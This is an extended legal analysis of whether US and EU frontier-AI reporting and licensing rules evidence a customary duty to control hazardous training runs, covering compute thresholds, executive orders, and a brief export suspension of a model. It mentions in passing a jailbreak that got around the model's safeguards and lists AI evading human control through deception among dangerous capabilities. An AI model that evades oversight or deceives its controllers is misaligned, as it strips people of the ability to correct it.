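# National frontier AI notification and licensing rules as evidence of international law on hazardous activities

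## Hazardous activities, customary law and what a national statute can prove

National frontier AI notification and licensing rules are laws that require developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to tell a public authority about their models or obtain its permission. The United States federal government introduced such a reporting duty in 2023 and later revoked it. The European Union, China, South Korea and some US states, including California and New York, also have such rules. The rules differ considerably in what they require of companies, and each is primarily domestic law.

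International law has long dealt with hazardous activities, meaning lawful activities that risk significant harm in another country through their physical consequences, such as running a chemical plant on a border river. A state that hosts one has duties towards its neighbours. What states do at home can also help form customary international law, or custom, which is unwritten law that arises from a general practice that states accept as law. Custom binds even countries that never signed a treaty. Read together, the AI laws could therefore be early evidence that states regard the largest training runs as hazardous activities, which they must control for the sake of other countries. They could also be like speed limits, which many countries have without owing it to other countries to have them.

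Choosing between these readings requires two texts by the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN expert body that codifies and develops international law. The *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (International Law Commission, 2001), or Prevention Articles, set out what a state must do about a hazardous activity. The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (United Nations, 2018) explain how to establish that a rule of custom exists. Their official version is in the ILC's yearbook (International Law Commission, 2022).

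### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its parameters using data, which is split into tokens such as words or parts of words. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic in that computation, either one addition or one multiplication. FLOPS, by contrast, means operations per second and measures a computer's speed. Most of the AI laws identify frontier models by the number of FLOP used to train them.

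Engineers usually estimate that number with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, or 4 more. Training an imaginary model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Two compute thresholds, above which a legal duty or presumption applies, recur in the AI laws: 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The imaginary model is over the first and under the second.

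A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether a run will cross a threshold. This makes the measure convenient for a regulator. However, the formula leaves out failed experiments and later rounds of training, and for models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, it counts only that fraction. More importantly for the legal question, FLOP measure the size of a run, not its danger. A legislature that writes a threshold into law assumes some connection between the two but does not necessarily explain it.

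### What the Prevention Articles require

The Prevention Articles address a gap in older law. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recounts that the ILC had worked since 1955 on the responsibility of states for wrongful acts, which left out lawful and careful conduct that still injures a neighbour. The ILC took up that problem in 1978, decided in 1992 to deal with prevention separately from compensation, and finished 19 articles on prevention in 2001. The standard illustration is the much older Trail Smelter arbitration, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in the American state of Washington. Smelting was legal, but the tribunal held that Canada had a duty to ensure that the smelter stopped causing the damage.

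Article 1 covers activities that meet four tests. International law must not prohibit the activity; it must take place in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control; it must carry a risk of significant transboundary harm; and the harm must come about through the activity's "physical consequences". A large training run meets the first two, since international law does not prohibit it and the data centre is in some state's territory. Whether it meets the third depends on how risky one believes the resulting model to be, and the fourth is the hardest to apply.

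The International Law Commission added the physical test to keep the subject manageable, and in particular to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. Its commentary requires that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the consequences flow from that quality. For example, the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode meets the test because it comes from the explosive nature of what is stored, but the possibility that someone will later use the weapons in a war does not. An earlier draft from June 2001 (International Law Commission, 2001) also said that the consequences must not flow "from an intervening policy decision". The final commentary omits those words, but this is weak evidence of a change in meaning because the weapons example stayed.

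Legislators worry about what a finished model might do or help someone to do, not about the training run itself, which draws electricity and heats a building. If a criminal uses a model to attack another country's power grid, the case resembles the weapons that somebody decides to fire. If a model causes damage because its developer has lost control of it, the case is closer to the exploding depot, though even then the harm comes from the model in operation and only indirectly from the training. Pemmaraju, who was the ILC's special rapporteur (the member in charge of the drafting) from 1997, is open to applying parts of the standard of care to cyberattacks. He also writes that some risks unrelated to physical consequences, where nobody can trace the harm to a source, need treatment on a different basis. Frontier AI could still meet the physical test, but anyone who relies on the Articles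 has to argue that it does.

States could make that argument easier. The ILC declined to annex a list of hazardous activities, partly because changing technology would soon make it outdated and partly because the risk depends so much on how and where an activity takes place. But it noted that any state may specify such activities in the national legislation that implements its duties of prevention. If a parliament named training runs above a certain size as a hazardous activity in such legislation, the statute would be strong evidence for the first reading of the AI laws.

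The definition of risk in Article 2 suits frontier AI better than the physical test does. It covers both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The threshold depends on probability and magnitude combined, so a very unlikely event can qualify if it would be catastrophic, while a very small chance of significant harm does not. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious or substantial. The countries need not share a border. The ILC assesses risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, even if the people running the activity thought it safe. An activity can also become hazardous later, for instance when scientists discover an unnoticed weakness. This standard is demanding and hard to apply to frontier AI, whose developers disagree about its dangers.

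Once an activity falls within the scope, Article 3 requires the state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm or at least to minimize the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, so the state must make the effort that can reasonably be expected of it but does not have to guarantee the result. It includes a continuing duty to find out which activities carry such a risk. Under Article 5, the state must pass the necessary legislation or take other action, including suitable monitoring. Where private companies run the activity, the state must set up a regulatory framework and apply it, but need not involve itself in operations.

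Articles 6 and 7 go further by requiring the state to authorize in advance every activity within their scope and any major change to one. After a suitable period, activities that were already under way need authorization too. If an operator breaks the terms, the state must act, and where necessary end the authorization. The state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other countries, including any environmental impact assessment. The ILC leaves the content of the assessment largely to national law. Operators normally prepare it, and an authority designated by the state evaluates it. Environmental impact assessment began in national law, and courts later recognized it as an international duty.

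Under Article 8, if the assessment shows a risk of significant transboundary harm, the government must notify the state that the harm could reach, send it the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for a reply before making its decision. The ILC connects this duty with the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, based a duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity". After consultations under Article 9, the notifying state may go ahead without the other state's consent, provided it takes that state's interests into account.

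Article 8 and the AI laws both use the word "notification", but for different duties. Under Article 8, a government informs another government that an activity on its own territory may harm the other state. The AI laws have companies inform their domestic regulator about a model or a training run. These filings do not count as compliance with Article 8, because they can be made without any foreign government being informed.

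Licensing, or prior authorization, makes a developer wait for permission, whereas a developer under a notification duty may proceed once it has told the authority what the law requires. Article 6 requires prior authorization, so if training runs were hazardous activities, a law that only made developers report them would fall short of the Articles. It might still help a state meet the more modest duties in Articles 3 and 5, since a government cannot assess a training run it does not know about.

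The Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them, and the UN index page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no instrument based on them. Their standing as custom varies by provision. Pemmaraju counts due diligence, authorization based on risk assessment, and the duty to inform and consult as custom that courts have confirmed, but he does not mention the six-month wait among them.

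### How to tell whether a practice has become law

If many more countries adopt AI laws, that would create an obligation under the test in the United Nations text only if there is a general practice and states accept that practice as law. State practice is what states do, including the laws they pass and how they apply them. Acceptance as law, or *opinio juris*, means that states follow the practice because they believe international law requires or permits it. Even a common practice is only usage if states lack that belief, and the ILC describes belief without practice as "mere aspiration".

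Each element needs its own evidence. The International Law Commission does not allow acceptance as law to be deduced from practice alone, because governments can do the same thing for different reasons. Arguments from national statutes tend to go wrong by inferring that, because several governments have put burdens on some of their most valuable companies and would not do so without a reason, they must feel bound to do it. The same document can serve as evidence for both elements, but it has to be examined twice, once for what the state did and once for why.

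The ILC also observes that state practice is more likely to reflect acceptance as law when it goes against the state's clear interests or burdens it heavily. A reporting rule that slowed down a country's leading developers would partly fit that description, which gives some support to treating it as evidence of international law. But a government has an obvious interest in protecting its own population from a dangerous product, and as long as that interest explains the rule, the burden on industry is weak evidence of an international obligation.

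Statutes readily count as state practice. Under the United Nations text, legislative and administrative acts are among the forms of state practice, no form ranks above another in the abstract, and conduct inside a country may be relevant. Acts that companies take on their own initiative do not count, so an AI developer's safety pledge is not state practice, although a government's reaction to it may be. The acts of a federal unit such as California are conduct of the United States, but they usually matter less than the central government's acts. The practice of an international organization counts most clearly where its members have transferred exclusive powers to it, as the members of the European Union have done in some fields.

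How authorities have interpreted and applied legislation may matter more than its text. A notification duty that no developer has ever had to perform is weak evidence of state practice, and the AI laws are recent. An assessment must also cover everything a state's organs have done on the matter, and that practice may carry less weight if it varies. The ILC applies this rule with some tolerance, recalling that the International Court of Justice once gave little weight to a few uncertainties in Norway's practice over a long period. Making a rule and then revoking it is a larger inconsistency than those uncertainties.

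Practice must also be general, which for the ILC means widespread, representative and consistent. No fixed number of states is necessary. A country with no developer near a compute threshold has had little occasion to legislate, so its silence is weak evidence for or against a rule. The practice of the states most involved in the activity, or most likely to be affected by the rule, is indispensable. On foreign investment, the ILC would look at both the countries that export capital and those that receive it. By analogy, an assessment of AI rules would have to cover the few countries where developers train the largest models and the many that might suffer if a model caused harm. A short period of practice can be enough, but there is no "instant custom".

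Consistency may be the hardest of these for the AI laws to meet. In the Fisheries case, the International Court of Justice concluded that a ten-mile limit was not a general rule of international law, because some states had adopted it but others used a different limit. Different FLOP thresholds would probably lead to the same conclusion. Describing the alleged rule more loosely, for example as a duty to keep informed about very large training runs, makes state practice look more uniform. But the looser rule also requires much less, and if it is vague enough, it adds nothing to the existing general duty of prevention.

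On a state's reasons for acting, the United Nations text separates a sense of legal obligation from political expediency, courtesy and convenience. Its example is the red carpet, which governments reliably roll out for visiting heads of state without thinking that the law requires it. A state's compliance with its own domestic law does not count as acceptance of an international rule either. The commentary to Conclusion 10 deals with statutes only briefly, but that passage is probably the most important in the document for present purposes. National legislation "is most often the product of political choices", but it may still be valuable evidence of acceptance as law, particularly where somebody has specified, for example when the legislature passed it, that customary international law mandates the statute or that the statute gives effect to such law.

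Evidence that a state regulated out of legal obligation is often found outside the statute's operative clauses, in a preamble, a minister's speech introducing the bill, a government legal opinion or a statement at the UN. The clearest evidence is an express public statement that custom requires the practice. A statement at the time that no such rule exists can cancel the effect of the practice. Other states' reactions also matter. If country A regulates its developers and country B had reason to react, B's response helps to establish a rule if B treats the regulation as something A owed it, but not if B merely notes an interesting foreign statute.

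The International Court of Justice has treated national statutes as evidence of state practice before. In Jurisdictional Immunities of the State, a 2012 case between Germany and Italy, it considered how far a state is immune from claims in another country's courts. Italy argued that immunity did not extend to the acts of armed forces during an armed conflict. The International Law Commission reports that the court surveyed state practice extensively, and that the practice it named as "of particular significance" included the legislation of states with immunity statutes, the judgments of national courts, the claims that states had made abroad and their statements during the drafting of a treaty on the subject. To assess whether states accepted the practice as law, the court also considered that states claiming immunity had asserted a right to it under international law and that states granting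 it had acknowledged an obligation to do so.

In the same case, the court also considered Greek practice. The Greek supreme court had once ruled in a way that supported Italy's argument, but the government refused to enforce that judgment and later Greek decisions went the other way. The court did not treat the one favourable judgment as the position of the state, and found that Greek practice as a whole contradicted Italy's argument.

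The immunity statutes had an advantage as evidence of custom that an AI statute lacks. A legislature that decides when people may sue a foreign state is deciding how to treat another state, and can hardly avoid taking a view of what international law allows. When it makes a developer report a training run, it is regulating a company, and although it may have foreign victims in mind, it can write the whole law without considering them. The immunity case therefore shows that statutes can be good evidence of custom, and why their subject and the surrounding statements matter so much.

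### Five questions for each law

The two bodies of law together suggest what to ask of each AI statute, decree or order.

1. **What triggers the duty?** It might be a compute threshold, a company's revenue, a release to the public or an official finding of danger. The closer the trigger comes to a risk of serious harm, the closer it is to Article 2. A FLOP count is at best a stand-in for that risk.
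2. **Is the regulated thing the training, the model, the release or the company?** The Prevention Articles are about activities. A law that applies only when a developer offers a model to the public says little about whether the state considers the training run hazardous.
3. **Does the developer need permission?** If it does, the law resembles Article 6. If it only has to file a notice, the law may serve monitoring, but it is not the authorization that the Articles call for.
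4. **Whose harm counts?** A statute may protect the state's own residents, or it may define harm by deaths and damage without regard to borders. Only harm in other countries engages the Prevention Articles, and a definition that happens to include foreigners is weaker evidence than one that mentions them.
5. **What reason did the state give?** A reference to a duty under international law would be worth more than any number of similar thresholds. Reasons such as consumer protection, national security or industrial policy point to domestic choice. If the state gave no reason at all, the ILC's starting point remains, which is that legislation is usually political.

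## The United States federal government: a reporting duty made and revoked

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without asking Congress. Section 4.2, which was in force for less than fifteen months, required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies developing the most powerful models report to the government, along with anyone who had a cluster of connected computers large enough to train one.

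### What section 4.2 required

The first group consisted of companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The Commerce Department repeated the definition in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, and gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to the version it offered to users.

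These companies had to report any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against intruders. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, which are the parameters that training produces, and how they secured them, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model. They had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and describe what they had done in response. Commerce could ask for anything else that bore on the safety and reliability of the models or on national security. The second group, owners of large computing clusters, had to report only that the clusters existed, where they were and how much computing power each had.

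The order set technical thresholds for Commerce to use until it adopted its own. The compute threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Nearly every model at the time was under the first threshold, and in September 2024 Commerce still thought that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". If the drafters had cared only about size, they would have had no reason to set a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models, so the thresholds were at least partly a stand-in for danger.

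The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War-era law granting presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. The Act lets the government demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Biden therefore needed no new statute, but Commerce had to justify the reports as a matter of defence. This calls for a little caution in reading motives into that justification, because an administration worried about harm to the whole world might have used the same Act simply because it was available.

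### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defence-related industry, sent a single mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. On 11 September 2024, it proposed a rule that would have required such reporting on a regular schedule, and gave the public a month to comment.

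Under the proposal, a company would have to email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects listed in section 4.2, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to finish an incomplete filing and seven to answer requests for clarification. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS. The definition of training included later rounds such as fine-tuning, which the usual formula for training compute leaves out.

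The same schedule applied to computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so reaching the 10^26 threshold would take longer.

The government would often have learned of a large run before it began, as a state must to assess a risk in advance. But a company that planned and started a run between two quarterly dates could report it after it had begun. The rule did not require the company to wait for BIS's questions or allow BIS to forbid the run, so it created a notification duty rather than a licensing requirement.

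The rule's scope was also odd for a law about hazardous activities. It applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to individuals located in the United States, and to organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. An American company training a model in another country would have had to report it. A foreign company training a model in a rented American data centre apparently would not have had to, although the owner of a sufficiently large cluster would have had to report the cluster. The Prevention Articles, by contrast, start with what happens on a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control.

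BIS gave four reasons for wanting the information, all concerning American defence. The government needed to know whether enough dual-use models would be available to arms manufacturers and other defence suppliers, and whether it should "stimulate development" of more. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for products in which an accident could kill someone, and whether they were secure against cyberattack. Finally, it had to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state actors using such models to develop weapons, and to ensure that safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate. The last reason is based on the models' dangers, but the first implies that the country might need more of them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Commerce was mainly trying to contain a hazardous activity.

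No final rule appears to have followed. As far as the proposal shows, the government therefore collected nothing under section 4.2 except the answers to the January 2024 survey. The Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so outsiders cannot judge how much the companies disclosed. Few companies can have been involved, since BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It expected the proposed reports to take all respondents together about 5,000 hours a year. A single confidential survey of a few companies provides little evidence of state practice.

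### Revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order, along with many others, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) justified them all together by accusing the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". It cited diversity programmes and border policy as examples, but gave no separate reason for ending the requirement to report on AI training.

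A reason came later, in the preamble to Trump's own AI order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It credits his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that its predecessor had placed on AI developers. This is an argument about the burden of regulation. The preamble does not mention the possibility that international law requires a state to monitor large training runs, so the revocation is not a formal rejection of such a rule. The revocation is still a problem for anyone citing the 2023 order as evidence of one, because the government dropped the practice apparently without feeling any need to explain how it would otherwise meet the obligation.

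### An export licence for model weights

The federal government came closest to a general licensing rule in export control law. In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required an export licence for certain model weights. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it would have added the weights to the list of items that BIS controls. The rule also capped how many advanced chips companies could export to particular countries. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation".

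The rule went further than section 4.2 by requiring a licence, but the licence was for exporting the weights. A company could have trained the largest model in the world in Texas and sold access to it in Ohio without a licence under this rule. Article 6 of the Prevention Articles is about permission for the activity itself, while an export rule is meant to keep valuable or dangerous technology out of the wrong hands abroad.

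### Voluntary reviews since June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, returned the federal government to examining AI models before release, but only with the developer's agreement. It set a 60-day deadline for a classified process to test the models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

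The order covers models based on their capabilities, not a compute threshold. Capability is more closely related to the risk of harm than a FLOP count is, but the order considers only capabilities for cyberattack and defence. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order continued a shift from AI safety to protection against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that the arrangement will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

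Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that an earlier outline had given the government 90 days. It interprets the order's shorter period and explicit disclaimer as signs that the administration wanted to see advanced systems without having to approve them. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) mentions reports that the White House edited the text in response to industry concerns. The disclaimer is the most direct federal statement on licensing so far, and it is hard to reconcile with a belief that states must authorize frontier AI in advance. However, it does not address international law and applies only to this section.

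The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary too. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump's signature makes it more than a company pledge, but a government that asks for voluntary restraint is not acting as though it had a duty to other countries to impose a binding rule.

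### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government stopped distribution of a frontier model already on the market. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of the same model by the American developer Anthropic. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to a restricted group. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that on 12 June it received an order to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It disabled the models for all customers to ensure compliance.

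The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreigners, and Anthropic complied by suspending access for everyone. The order was an "is informed" letter, by which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

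The letter relied on two provisions. One is a regulation on exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that these provisions fit the letter poorly. The regulation applies to users from certain countries, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners and did not name the military-intelligence uses it was meant to prevent. More basically, American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. BIS itself had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

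Commerce could reply that access is enough to copy much of what a model can do through distillation, which involves sending the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay responds that software raises a similar problem, because a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exempt that version. It concludes that the legal basis was novel and uncertain. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

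The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that the government had given only verbal evidence. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told members of Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked who had done the analysis, he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, was responsible for such assessments.

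The controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A small group of American cybersecurity firms had already regained access to Mythos 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that BIS had evaluated the remaining "diversion risks", the risks of the models reaching the wrong people, and that exporting the models no longer required a licence. The German broadcaster DW cites a letter seen by Reuters in which Lutnick said that the government had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made several commitments, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. In Fortune, Bove (2026) reports Lutnick's claim that officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

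In practice this looked a lot like licensing, because a company could not offer its main product until officials were satisfied, and it gave undertakings to satisfy them. The Prevention Articles also expect a state to act against an activity that is already under way. Judging only by the effects, one might say that the United States briefly required authorization for a frontier model, ten days after a presidential order disclaimed any such requirement. The two actions did not formally conflict, because Commerce acted under export law and the disclaimer covered only section 3 of Trump's order.

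The resemblance is weaker in law. Anthropic needed no permission to train the models, to keep running them internally with American staff, or to sell them to Americans. The order named two models of one company, in a confidential letter, and set no standard that another developer could have followed. Commerce also wanted to keep an American capability away from foreigners, whereas the Prevention Articles protect people abroad from what happens on a state's territory. Lutnick spoke of diversion and American interests, though denying a dangerous tool to the world may incidentally protect other countries too. Tech Policy Press, an online journal on technology and democracy, wrote that the episode showed officials stretching export rules to cover technologies they do not fit well, which seems right. The episode is better evidence that the government lacked a suitable law than that it had adopted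 a licensing policy.

Anthropic made a similar complaint from the company's side. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

### State laws and the bills in Congress

No such statute existed by December 2026. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law. The main federal effort had been to stop them through preemption, by which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 then set up a Justice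 Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

These moves had limited legal effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, but Colorado replaced the law before a court ruled. California's SB 53, discussed later, remained in place. The administration also did not oppose every kind of reporting. The White House's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting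 state laws. The administration objected at least partly to having 50 sets of rules.

The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines federal duties with preemption. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. They had first circulated a draft that would have suspended some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Act would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold of the 2023 order, and would require them to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing safety.

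It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model if the developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This emergency power would be a larger step towards the Prevention Articles than anything the federal government has done, because the Secretary could stop a training run for being dangerous. It would still not be licensing, since a developer could start without permission and continue unless the Secretary intervened.

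After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her new version would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build better ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

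Other proposals would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democratic congressman Ted Lieu plans to promote, would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until Congress created an agency to oversee it. Crowell & Moring also mention a planned bill that would punish the deployment of models that destroy civilian populations as "crimes against humanity". That term comes from international criminal law and concerns the guilt of individuals, not what the United States owes its neighbours. Until Congress passes one of these bills, they are evidence of what some legislators want and carry little weight as state practice.

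### The five questions

The answers for the 2023 duty and for federal policy in December 2026 differ more on what the government regulates than on why.

| Question | Reporting duty of 2023 | Policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data, as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities; a separate threshold for clusters | Cyber capability, on a classified test; for an export letter, Commerce's view of the risk |
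| What does it regulate? | Training runs, including planned ones, and the resulting weights, safety tests and computing clusters | Models shortly before release, with the developer's consent; exports, by order |
| Does the developer need permission? | No | Not to train a model or release it at home; Commerce can demand an export licence |
| Whose harm counts? | Harm to American security, the economy and public health | Harm to American networks, infrastructure and security |
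| What reason did the state give? | National defence | Innovation, cybersecurity and national security |

The 2023 duty is the better evidence for the hazardous-activity reading, mainly because it covered the training run itself and could apply before the run began. It is weaker on the last two answers, because two passages of the order treat foreigners as a possible source of harm and not as its victims. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required a report on models that might present chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear "risks to the United States". Section 4.2 also provided for checks on the foreign customers of American computing services to identify malicious hackers.

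Elsewhere, the order told Commerce to consult the public on "potential voluntary, regulatory, and international mechanisms" for managing the risks of models whose weights anyone can download. This shows that the administration saw the problem as partly international. But the order listed international mechanisms as an option to explore alongside voluntary ones, and governments don't usually describe duties they already have that way.

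## The European Union: notifying the Commission of models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and manage the risks. The Commission alone enforces this chapter, through its AI Office.

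The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the chapter. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

### From a compute estimate to a notice

Under *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The article presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, a threshold one-tenth of the American one.

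The Commission counts more computation than the usual rule of thumb. Its guidelines include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training data produced by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Failed experiments and safety tests do not count. Training a larger model from which a smaller one is distilled does not count either, so the smaller model could acquire many of the larger one's abilities without crossing the threshold. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

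*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Notice can therefore be due during training. *Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of computing resources in advance, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. (A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law that helps to interpret the law but creates no duty by itself.)

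Because the planning comes before the main training run, under the guidelines the provider should estimate the total compute before that run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is over 10^25 FLOP. For the imaginary model described earlier, at 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks could expire before training had begun. If the estimate is under the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a company that expects 9 × 10^24 FLOP could end up at almost 1.2 × 10^25.

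The notice can be very short. It must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider made the estimate. The American duty of 2023 also covered security measures and the results of safety tests. In the EU, other provisions cover such information, and the AI Office mainly learns from the notice that a large model is coming.

A provider can use the notice to argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue unless and until the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the argument. The guidelines do not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risks that the safeguards are there to reduce. One would usually think about hazardous activities in the same way, and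 would still consider a chemical plant hazardous if it had excellent safety valves.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's capabilities, its access to tools and its number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A provider that fails to make a required notification risks a fine as well as designation.

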